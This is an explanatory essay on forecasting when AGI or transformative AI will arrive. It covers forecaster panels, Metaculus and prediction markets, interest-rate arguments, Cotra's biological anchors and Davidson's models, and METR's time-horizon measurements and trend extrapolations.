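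By spring 2026 the superforecasters had come to expect faster progress than the experts on several questions. Their median date for AI reaching an 80% time horizon of eight hours was 2028, against 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public. They also expected AGI three years sooner than the experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked the same people twice, nine months apart, how much AI would matter by 2040, on a scale where 8 is a technology as important as electricity and 9 is one as important as agriculture. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 and the experts' by 0.20, but the experts' average was still slightly higher. Todd's order therefore fits the 2025 forecasts but may not fit the next set.

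The Forecasting Research Institute has a longer record from an older contest, the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people spent four months forecasting threats to humanity, including AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. According to an Institute post that Hadshar co-wrote, participants went through four stages and had incentives to argue persuasively as well as forecast accurately. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later scored the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025 and found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall.

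The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) reported that superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI did, which gives Brier scores of 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts. The experts did better, but both scores are far worse than the 0.25 that anyone could have got by answering 50%. One question is weak evidence about a group's skill, since even for well-calibrated forecasters, about one in 50 events given a 2% chance should happen. Several misses on AI in the same direction are stronger evidence, but not as strong as several independent misses, because a single mistaken belief about how fast AI is improving can cause all of them.

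The company leaders are the hardest to rank, because Todd judges them on public statements rather than a fixed list of questions. Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' predictions as human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, and most of those years are still in the future.

### How Metaculus and prediction markets settle an AGI question

Metaculus' best-known AGI question asks when a single system will first meet four conditions. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test against judges who are trying to expose it, assemble a complicated model car from the instructions, score highly on a broad exam of academic knowledge, and solve programming problems like those in job interviews. The question resolves only when one system meets all four. If AI met the other three conditions by 2027 but couldn't assemble the car until 2034, the official date of AGI would be 2034.

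As of February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2020 their median had been 50 years away, but over the year to February 2026 both dates moved two years later. Sarma and colleagues argue that the dates come out too early because a platform has to choose narrow, checkable conditions, which are easier to meet than a broad idea of AGI. The robotics condition has the opposite effect. A reader who mostly cares about AI that can do research has no simple way to correct for both.

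On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay, say, $1 if an event happens. A price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30%. Prices are a poor guide to the chances of distant events because a buyer's money is tied up until the question settles. Suppose everyone agrees that AGI has a 90% chance of arriving by 2040, and a contract bought in 2026 pays out in 2040. If savings earn 4% a year, the contract is worth only 52 cents in 2026, which a reader could mistake for a 52% chance. Sarma and colleagues add that when few people trade a contract, someone with enough money can move its price to promote a preferred story about AI.

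These platforms have a good record on ordinary questions. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes a study of about a million settled questions from four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, but the forecasts were consistently biased in some of the areas with the greatest consequences. Even a short-range question can fail to settle. Metaculus' *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks* covered scores before September 2026, and the platform annulled the part about FrontierMath's hardest tier.

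### The panel's own date for AGI

LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. It dates AGI to the year in which more than half of its panelists agree that such a system exists. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

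The experts' dates assume that AGI arrives this century, which makes them earlier than unconditional forecasts would be. If there is an 80% chance that AGI arrives this century, and a 50% chance that it then arrives by 2050, the unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 is 40%. The experts' 75% date under the same assumption was 2065, which gives an unconditional chance of 60% by that year. Interpolating between the two puts their unconditional 50% date at about 2057. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions, but it is a fairer comparison with the Metaculus figure of 2033. The remaining gap of more than 20 years reflects differences in both the definitions of AGI and the people surveyed.

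People who report forecasts can also misread questions that depend on a vote. An early LEAP question described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of panelists would choose each description when the time came. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%, which Murphy and colleagues first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, objected that the share of votes a panelist expects "rapid" to get is different from the probability that it wins a majority. One panelist might be certain that 23% of colleagues will vote for "rapid", and so think a majority for it is impossible. Another might see a 23% chance that everyone votes for it. Both would enter 23%. According to a comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Institute then changed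 its wording.

A commenter on titotal's post also pointed out that panelists who expected less progress than the "slow" description had no lower option to choose. Even that description has AI completing about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots loading dishwashers.

### Inferring a timeline from interest rates

Financial markets might provide a forecast of AI timelines without a survey. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued in *AGI and the EMH* (2023) that long-term, inflation-adjusted interest rates would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon. People have less reason to save today if they expect to be far richer in 20 years, or expect AI to have killed them by then. When people save less, borrowers have to offer higher interest rates.

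A standard formula for the real interest rate is ρ + δ + θ*g*, where ρ is people's impatience, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, *g* is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. If ρ is 1%, θ is 1, growth is 2% and there is no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. Growth of 20% a year would raise it to 21%, and a 5% yearly risk of extinction would add another five points. In early 2023, long-dated, inflation-protected US government bonds paid less than 2%. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish concluded that investors either did not expect transformative AI in the next 30 years or had badly mispriced bonds.

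Most steps of this argument can be disputed. Investors who expect extinction gain little from a bet that pays off just before it, so they may not bother to correct the price. Those who expect AGI soon may also have too little money to move the world's bond markets. The formula assumes that savers will share in the growth. If they expect AI to take their jobs while the owners of capital collect the gains, they have reason to save more, which would push rates down. Government deficits and central banks also move rates, so a rise would be hard to interpret.

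Low interest rates in 2023 were probably decent evidence that most investors weren't expecting explosive growth, but investors have no track record on AGI either.

### Predictions that stay 20 years away

For decades, forecasters have been wrong about when AGI would arrive. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. In more than a third of them, the predicted date was 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. A date that far off is near enough to interest people but distant enough that few will remember to check it. If forecasters always say "about 20 years", their dates don't help us estimate when AGI will arrive.

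Sarma and colleagues warn that the dataset is small. It averages roughly 16 predictions a decade and includes only people who published a date, which leaves out most of those who thought the question unanswerable.

The pattern is still a useful check on current forecasts. The LEAP medians of 2050 and 2047 were 24 and 21 years away when the panel gave them, and the AI Impacts date of 2047 was 24 years away in 2023. All three fall inside Armstrong and Sotala's range. This could be a coincidence, but forecasters may be choosing the 2040s partly out of habit. The Metaculus median, by contrast, went from 50 years away to about seven in six years, so those forecasters were at least responding to something other than the passage of time.

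### From benchmarks to AGI

People who are good at forecasting elections may not be good at forecasting an unprecedented technology. In the 2022 tournament, 33 superforecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using Metaculus' definition. 80,000 Hours points out that events had already disproved some of their predictions about the growth of training compute, which should be easier to forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but says researchers still need to learn how quickly that skill fades on less ordinary ones.

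Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores might not help much either, because people disagree about what a high score means. METR (2025) and the Institute asked eight specialists in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how various test results would change their expectations. The respondents would barely change their forecasts of how much AI progress would speed up, even if AI beat people on a benchmark of day-long research tasks.

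In spring 2026, the LEAP experts expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2030, but did not expect AGI until around 2050, even assuming that it comes this century. If AI reaches the software milestone two years earlier than they expected and the gap between the two stays the same, AGI moves only to around 2048. Most of their timeline is that 20-year gap, which lies beyond the benchmarks and which no question settled so far tests directly.

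Progress in mathematics is some reason to think those 20 years are too many. In 2025 the median LEAP expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, the same month it reached 94% on FrontierMath. If the solution is correct, the delay Todd expected between success on hard tests and original discoveries barely existed. But a proof is much easier to check than the work done in most jobs. AI has had no large effect on employment so far, which could be because other work is harder to automate or because companies have been slow to adopt AI.

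## The biological anchors model of the computing power AGI needs

A compute model estimates how much computation it would take to train the AI and then when a developer could pay for that much, whereas surveys and panels ask people for a date. The most influential example is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. The report tries to forecast when transformative AI (TAI) will arrive.

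The report measures compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. The amounts in the report differ so much that they are easier to compare in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Cotra asked when a developer could afford to train one transformative model, assuming that compute is the main obstacle. Epoch AI's summary of the report gives a reason to take this assumption seriously: researchers had proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades before there was enough compute to make them competitive. The model ignores regulation and other outside events that could interrupt progress, so its dates are conditional on no such interruption.

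### Six comparisons with biology

Nobody knows how much compute a transformative model needs. Because the human brain shows that general intelligence is possible, Cotra asked how much computation it took to produce one, which depends on what counts as training a brain.

One option is to count the computation in a single human lifetime. A brain performs perhaps 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, for a total of 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because AI models need far more examples than people do. She then gave very little probability to amounts that companies had already used, because someone would have noticed if 10²³ FLOP were enough. The resulting median was about 10²⁸ FLOP.

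Another option is to count the computation done by all animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, that the average one had a nervous system like a tiny worm's, performing 10⁴ FLOP a second, and that 10¹⁶ seconds have passed since the first neurons. Multiplying these three numbers gives 10⁴¹ FLOP.

Three of the six comparisons use only the brain's size and ask what it would take to train an artificial neural network that big:

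training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *D*

*F* is the compute the model uses in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra put it at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her estimate for the brain. *D* is the number of data points, which grows with the number of adjustable values in the network. *H* is the effective horizon length, or how much experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Predicting the next word gives feedback almost at once, but learning to run a company might take years per data point. In the middle case, *H* is about nine hours, or 3 × 10⁴ seconds, and *D* is roughly 10¹⁴. The total is 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

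The genome comparison assumes a model that computes as fast as the human brain but has only as many adjustable values as the human genome has bytes, about 750 million. Evolution produced large brains by searching through compact genomes, and perhaps researchers could search through similarly compact designs for large models. Cotra doubted that they could soon design anything so compact.

| Comparison | Median FLOP needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
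|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | none given | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgments, and she expected other people's to differ. In the last row she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century, so the model's probability of its arrival by 2100 cannot exceed 90%.

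### When the compute becomes affordable

The compute a developer can afford is the amount it will spend on one training run multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys. Meanwhile, better algorithms reduce the compute required. Training a transformative model becomes affordable when

spending × FLOP per dollar ≥ FLOP required with 2020 methods ÷ efficiency gain since 2020

Multiplying both sides by the efficiency gain puts everything that grows on the left. The left side is then effective compute, and the right side is a fixed target. (The AI Futures Project's model also sets a target in effective compute, for its Automated Coder.)

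Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. According to Epoch AI's summary of the other assumptions, spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's GDP, and the price of compute halves every two and a half years until it has fallen a millionfold. Algorithmic progress halves the compute required every two to three and a half years, depending on the comparison.

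Suppose, for illustration, that the target is ten orders of magnitude above today's effective compute. If effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, or about 3.2-fold, the gap closes in 10 / 0.5 = 20 years. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 27-fold a year, or about 1.43 orders of magnitude, and the gap closes in 10 / 1.43, or about seven years.

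Faster growth also makes the choice of biological comparison matter less. The medians in the table span 13 orders of magnitude. The dates from the lifetime and evolution comparisons are 26 years apart at the slower rate, but only nine years apart at the faster rate.

The seven-year figure would require an enormous increase in spending, though. Compute growing 4.5-fold a year would increase about 37,000-fold in seven years. If prices halve every two and a half years, cheaper chips would account for a factor of seven, and spending would have to rise 5,400-fold. A $1 billion training run would become a $5.4 trillion one, while 1% of American GDP is only about $300 billion. Growth this fast can close a small gap, but it probably can't last long enough to close a large one unless better algorithms make up more of the difference.

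### Cotra's dates in 2020 and 2022

With Cotra's inputs, the chance that a transformative model is affordable is about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Epoch AI. The median is 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. Someone would still have to build and train the affordable model, and she thought the biological anchors model overstated the chance of transformative AI by very early dates because unforeseen bottlenecks could delay it. She also thought it understated the chance by later dates, because researchers would have had time to find other routes to transformative AI.

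In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to 2040. The most important reason was that she required less of the model. She had pictured one that could do nearly everything a remote worker can, especially scientific research, but now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. AI research also seems to need less training on long tasks, since there is plenty of code to learn from and tests give quick feedback. She therefore gave more weight to the shorter horizons in the table.

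She had also underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. Hadshar lists three causes in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*: newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one Cotra had used as a reference, large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and developers had learned to use more of each chip's capacity. Together these made her estimate too low by nearly a factor of ten. At half an order of magnitude a year, that accounts for about two of the ten years the median moved.

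### A forecast based on past failure

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, tried a method called "semi-informative priors", which needs no estimate of what a transformative model requires. In its simplest form, its only input is how long people have tried to build such AI without success. According to Epoch AI's review of timeline models, the method generalises Laplace's rule of succession, an 18th-century formula for the chance of an event that has never happened.

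Under Laplace's rule, after *n* failures and no successes, the next attempt has a 1 / (*n* + 2) chance of succeeding. AI research began as a field in 1956. If each year counts as one attempt, there had been 64 failures by 2020, so the chance for the following year was 1/66, or 1.5%. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* years is *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1). For the 16 years to 2036, that is 16/81, or about 20%.

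The rule implies, absurdly, that the first year of research had a 50% chance of success. Davidson's version lets the forecaster choose that first chance, *p*, and after *n* failed attempts the chance for the next one is 1 / (1/*p* + *n*). If *p* is 1 in 300, the chance for the year after 2020 is 1/364, and the chance by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%. The result depends almost entirely on the starting guess, since 64 years of failure only lower the yearly chance from 1/300 to 1/364.

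The result also depends on what counts as an attempt. If the forecaster counts hours of research rather than years, and the next 16 years contain as much research as the previous 64, Laplace's rule gives about a 50% chance of AGI by 2036 instead of 20%.

Davidson's combined forecast was 6% by 2030, 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. This is close to Cotra's forecast for 2030 but less than a quarter of hers for 2050. The method is a useful check on the belief that the next decade must be special. But it doesn't use evidence of what AI can already do, so a year in which AI learns to write software counts as a failure to reach AGI, just like any year in the 1970s. When Epoch AI's staff rated five such models around 2022, they gave Cotra's an average weight of 50% and Davidson's 28%.

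### Davidson's 2023 takeoff model

Cotra had projected spending, prices and algorithmic progress as separate trends. In 2023 Davidson added a feedback loop to her framework in a model of takeoff, the period in which AI that improves AI advances from roughly human level to far beyond it. In this loop, AI that can do part of the research on chips and algorithms adds to the total research effort, which speeds up progress and soon produces AI that can do more of the research. According to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), this addition moved the median from 2053 to 2043.

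In the invented example of a gap of ten orders of magnitude, effective compute again grows by half an order of magnitude a year, but AI now doubles that rate when four orders remain and doubles it again when two remain. The first six orders take 12 years, the next two take two years and the last two take one, so the gap closes in 15 years instead of 20. A government would have one year to react during the last two orders, instead of the four years that the earlier pace suggested.

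### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected Cotra's whole approach. Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Bio Anchors* and found two of Yudkowsky's arguments the most persuasive. One is that forecasters shouldn't use biological comparisons at all, because evolution and human engineers search for designs so differently that knowing how much computing power one search takes is little help in estimating how much the other takes.

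Yudkowsky also argued that AI advances through unpredictable changes of paradigm, not steady gains in efficiency. If algorithms had become about 50 times more efficient since before deep learning, he reasoned, then the old techniques with 50 times the compute should match anything AI did in 2021. He considered this plainly false.

Research on language models partly supports him. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, which draws on work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, describes how the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models, replaced an older design, the LSTM, in 2017 and 2018. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so no single multiplier can convert compute for one design into compute for the other. A forecaster can still use an average rate over a limited range.

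In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agrees with most of the specific criticisms he has heard but still finds the method useful for setting limits. Epoch AI similarly argues that training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build transformative AI, so the date when it becomes affordable is a soft upper limit, and a cleverer method could arrive sooner. This is a reasonable defence of the report, but an upper limit is a weaker claim than a median of 2050 and gives little help to anyone asking how soon transformative AI could come.

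Alexander points out that by 2026 no new paradigm had overturned the trends Cotra relied on. Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would arrive earlier than Cotra estimated, because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better. Deep learning has so far done well enough that his conclusion about timing looks more accurate, although Cotra seems to have better described how AI would progress.

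The stranger comparisons don't seem to have caused the error either. Alexander found that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates, because the highest and lowest comparisons roughly cancel out. He also considers a horizon of seconds ruled out, since AI can already do most tasks that take people seconds. This seems to confuse how long a task takes with how long feedback takes during training. If anything, language models support the short-horizon comparison. They learn mostly by predicting the next piece of text, which gives feedback in about a second, yet they now finish tasks that take people hours.

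### Growth rates since 2020

The date the model gives for AGI depends heavily on how fast effective compute grows. Superforecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament forecast several of Cotra's inputs, and Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years and compute prices to halve every 4.1 years. Cotra's figure was about 2.5 years for both.

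| Model | Source of the growth rates | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | Superforecasters, 2022 | about 2090 |
| Cotra's | Cotra, 2020 | 2052 |
| Davidson's | Davidson, 2023 | 2043 |
| Davidson's | Epoch AI's data, 2025 | 2030 |

The first two rows use identical estimates of the compute required, yet they lie almost 40 years apart. The superforecasters were too cautious about spending. They expected the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and one had already cost more by 2023. (They didn't endorse the model either. Asked directly, they gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance by 2070, while the model with their inputs gave about 35%.)

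The last row comes from a 2025 review by John Crox, which *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* describes. Crox found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra and Davidson had assumed 3.6-fold. Their assumptions about spending and prices were close, but they left out the increase in training time. Their main error was in algorithmic progress, which they put at about 1.3-fold a year, compared with Epoch AI's figure of threefold.

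Cotra warned that she had spent the least time on this input. Her main source was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match a 2012 image-recognition system called AlexNet. The compute required had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed a slower rate for transformative AI, because researchers can improve faster on one narrow test than on something so broad. Her reasoning was sensible, but it moved the estimate in the wrong direction. Matching AlexNet was an easy task with few gains left to find, and later research found much faster progress on harder tasks.

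Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had criticised the model for treating such rates as single known values. Using a range of possible rates would have widened the forecast and raised the probability of AGI by 2030 above 8%.

Newer estimates of algorithmic progress are higher still. Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. Their 2025 paper, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, puts models tested on different benchmarks on a common scale to compare old and new ones, and estimates about sixfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) reports 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025, counting improvements made after the main training run. That range is for the compute needed to match a level of ability some model has already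 reached, and it may depend heavily on a few models that used far more compute than they needed. Forecasts of new abilities should probably not use it.

Training compute has grown more slowly than the 4.5-fold a year in the invented example. Alexander reports that Crox's review put the growth at 3.6-fold a year. GPT-3 used about 10²³ FLOP in 2020. If a leading model in 2026 uses 10²⁶ FLOP, a round number chosen for illustration, training compute has grown about 3.2-fold a year, slightly less than Crox's figure.

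*My picture of the present in AI* (2026) attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of overall progress to algorithms. If compute grows 3.2-fold a year and is the only other contributor, a 60% share implies algorithmic gains of 5.6-fold a year, close to the sixfold estimate. An 80% share would imply gains of 100-fold a year, which is hard to believe.

The assumed 10²⁶ operations can also be roughly compared with Cotra's table, which is based on 2020 methods. If efficiency triples every year, it rises about 700-fold in six years, so 10²⁶ operations in 2026 are equivalent to 7 × 10²⁸ in 2020. If it grows sixfold every year, they are equivalent to about 5 × 10³⁰. Either way, a model of that size would have passed the lifetime median of 10²⁸, and at the higher rate it would be close to the short-horizon median of 10³¹. AI has not yet changed the economy as the Industrial Revolution did, so if the assumed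 figure is about right, the lifetime estimate was probably too low, unless adoption is lagging.

From there, the middle comparison, at 3 × 10³⁴, is four to six orders of magnitude away. If both growth rates continue, effective compute would reach it in three to six years, and the long-horizon median of 10³⁸ in six to nine. These dates are only as reliable as the guesses about biology behind them. They also assume that efficiency gains measured on benchmarks apply equally to transformative work, which Cotra doubted. Sarma and colleagues, who found that compute-based models now centre on the 2030s, want independent researchers to challenge such assumptions as they would in climate modelling.

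The two growth rates may also be linked, because researchers need compute to test new algorithms. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as depending partly on investment in compute, and warn that compute may not keep growing at its current rate through 2030.

Suppose that in the seven-year example, spending reaches its limit after three years, and compute then grows only as fast as prices fall, about 1.3-fold a year. If algorithmic efficiency keeps growing sixfold a year, the gap closes after about nine years in total. If algorithmic progress slows to twofold a year because researchers have less new compute for experiments, the gap closes after 16 to 17 years.

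## METR's time horizon and the extrapolation of a trend

Forecasters who don't want to guess how much compute AGI needs can measure what AI can already do and extend the trend. Most tests are unsuitable for this, because leading models reach the top score within a few years and scores on different tests can't be compared. In March 2025, the testing organisation METR proposed a measure called the time horizon, which works for both the weak language models of 2019 and much stronger ones. An AI's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

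The chart of this trend soon spread well beyond the field. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) credits it with helping to start the campaign to slow AI development, whose supporters include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. The chart measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often misread it as showing how long an AI can work unattended. AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster than a person would.

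### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The 66 shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, take a person one to 30 seconds. Another 97 take from a minute to about 30 hours. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes one minute, fixing a bug in the input to a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies 30-fold takes eight hours. The last seven are machine learning research problems of about eight hours each. A program scores every task.

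METR then timed professionals on the tasks. They had about five years of relevant experience on average and made more than 800 attempts, lasting 2,529 hours in total. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long.

Thirteen AI models, from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, attempted the same tasks, usually about eight times each. For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length:

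chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is 50% for any value of β.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which implies that β was close to 1. The odds of success are then *h* / *t*, or about four to one for a 15-minute task and one to four for a four-hour task. On the same curve, the model would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 36 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones would distort the result.

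At an AI's 50% horizon, its chance of success can still vary widely between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who learns which tasks the model can handle can get much more reliable work out of it than "50%" suggests.

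Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. The 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days, and the 80% horizon every 213 days. They trust this slope more than any single model's horizon because an unusually hard set of tasks would lower every model's horizon together, which would affect the slope less.

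### Version 1.1 and the limits of the test

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* introduced a larger set of 228 tasks. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but people had been timed on only five of the 31, and METR estimated the length of the rest.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
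| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1.8 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The first four rows are METR's January estimates. In March METR corrected a statistical mistake, and its figure for Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

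The ranges widen towards the bottom of the table because the best models failed so few tasks. Cotra (2026), who now works at METR, counted 19 software tasks in the set that would take a person more than eight hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, the data can barely distinguish a ten-hour horizon from a 50-hour one. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the new set "nearly saturated" within weeks of its release.

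In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The model's 80% horizon, 3.1 hours, was short enough to measure reliably. It was about 12 times the figure for Claude 3.7 Sonnet some 14 months earlier, which implies a doubling roughly every four months.

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a new version, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which tests abilities that matter for automating AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the tests include much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially. Newsroom America also says the original chart showed a doubling every four months, but the original figure was seven months. Four months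 is closer to the rate since 2023.

### From a trend to a date

If the trend continues, the time until AI reaches a target horizon is

waiting time = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm gives the number of doublings still needed. Suppose the current horizon is five hours, about that of Opus 4.5, and the target is a working month of 167 hours. The target is 33.4 times the current horizon, or 5.06 doublings away. At 210 days each, those would take 1,063 days, or 2.9 years.

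| Target | Doublings from 5 hours | Wait at 210 days | Wait at 135 days | Wait at 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week (40 hours) | 3.0 | 1.7 years | 1.1 years | 0.7 years |
| Working month (167 hours) | 5.1 | 2.9 years | 1.9 years | 1.2 years |
| Working year (2,000 hours) | 8.6 | 5.0 years | 3.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 14.0 | 8.0 years | 5.2 years | 3.4 years |

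If the current horizon is ten hours instead of five, the trend reaches every target one doubling sooner, which is seven months at the slow rate. Changing the target from a working month to a working year adds 3.6 doublings, or about two years at that rate. The measured horizon would have to be wrong by a factor of 12 to change the forecast as much. For most models the uncertainty is much smaller, but the range for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans a factor of 12.

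The target also includes a required success rate. When β is 1, requiring 80% success instead of 50% makes the horizon four times shorter, so reaching the target takes two more doublings.

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues projected that AI would reach a one-month horizon between late 2028 and early 2031. With a starting horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 and a doubling time of 129 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2023, the formula gives mid-2027 for one month and September 2028 for one year. At an 80% success rate, starting from the Mythos figure, AI would reach one month in spring 2028. A newspaper could call any of these dates "METR's trend", although they span more than a year and none of them is a date for AGI. To date AGI, a forecaster must first decide which horizon, if any, would be enough, and METR's measurements do not settle that.

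### Whether the trend bends upward

A constant doubling time gives a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic scale. Some forecasters expect the line to curve upward, with each doubling taking less time than the last. People can keep a project going for years, so an AI that matched them at every length of task would have no upper limit on its horizon, and constant doubling never produces an unlimited horizon.

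Even a slight bend in the trend changes the forecast for distant targets. Suppose the next doubling takes 135 days and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before. The time horizon then reaches a working month in 1.5 years, instead of 1.9 with a constant doubling time, and a working year in 2.2 years instead of 3.2. Infinitely many doublings would take a total of 135 / 0.1 = 1,350 days, so the horizon becomes infinite after 3.7 years.

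The trend has become steeper. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at around 135 days for that year, compared with 185 for 2024 and 210 historically. But Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon by that month was a real possibility, and GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours on the original tasks.

METR compared the doubling times on its old and new sets of tasks:

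| Models included | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of the steepening comes from the choice of tasks. The new set lowered the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made growth since 2023 look faster without any change in the models. (The two figures for 2019 match partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models.)

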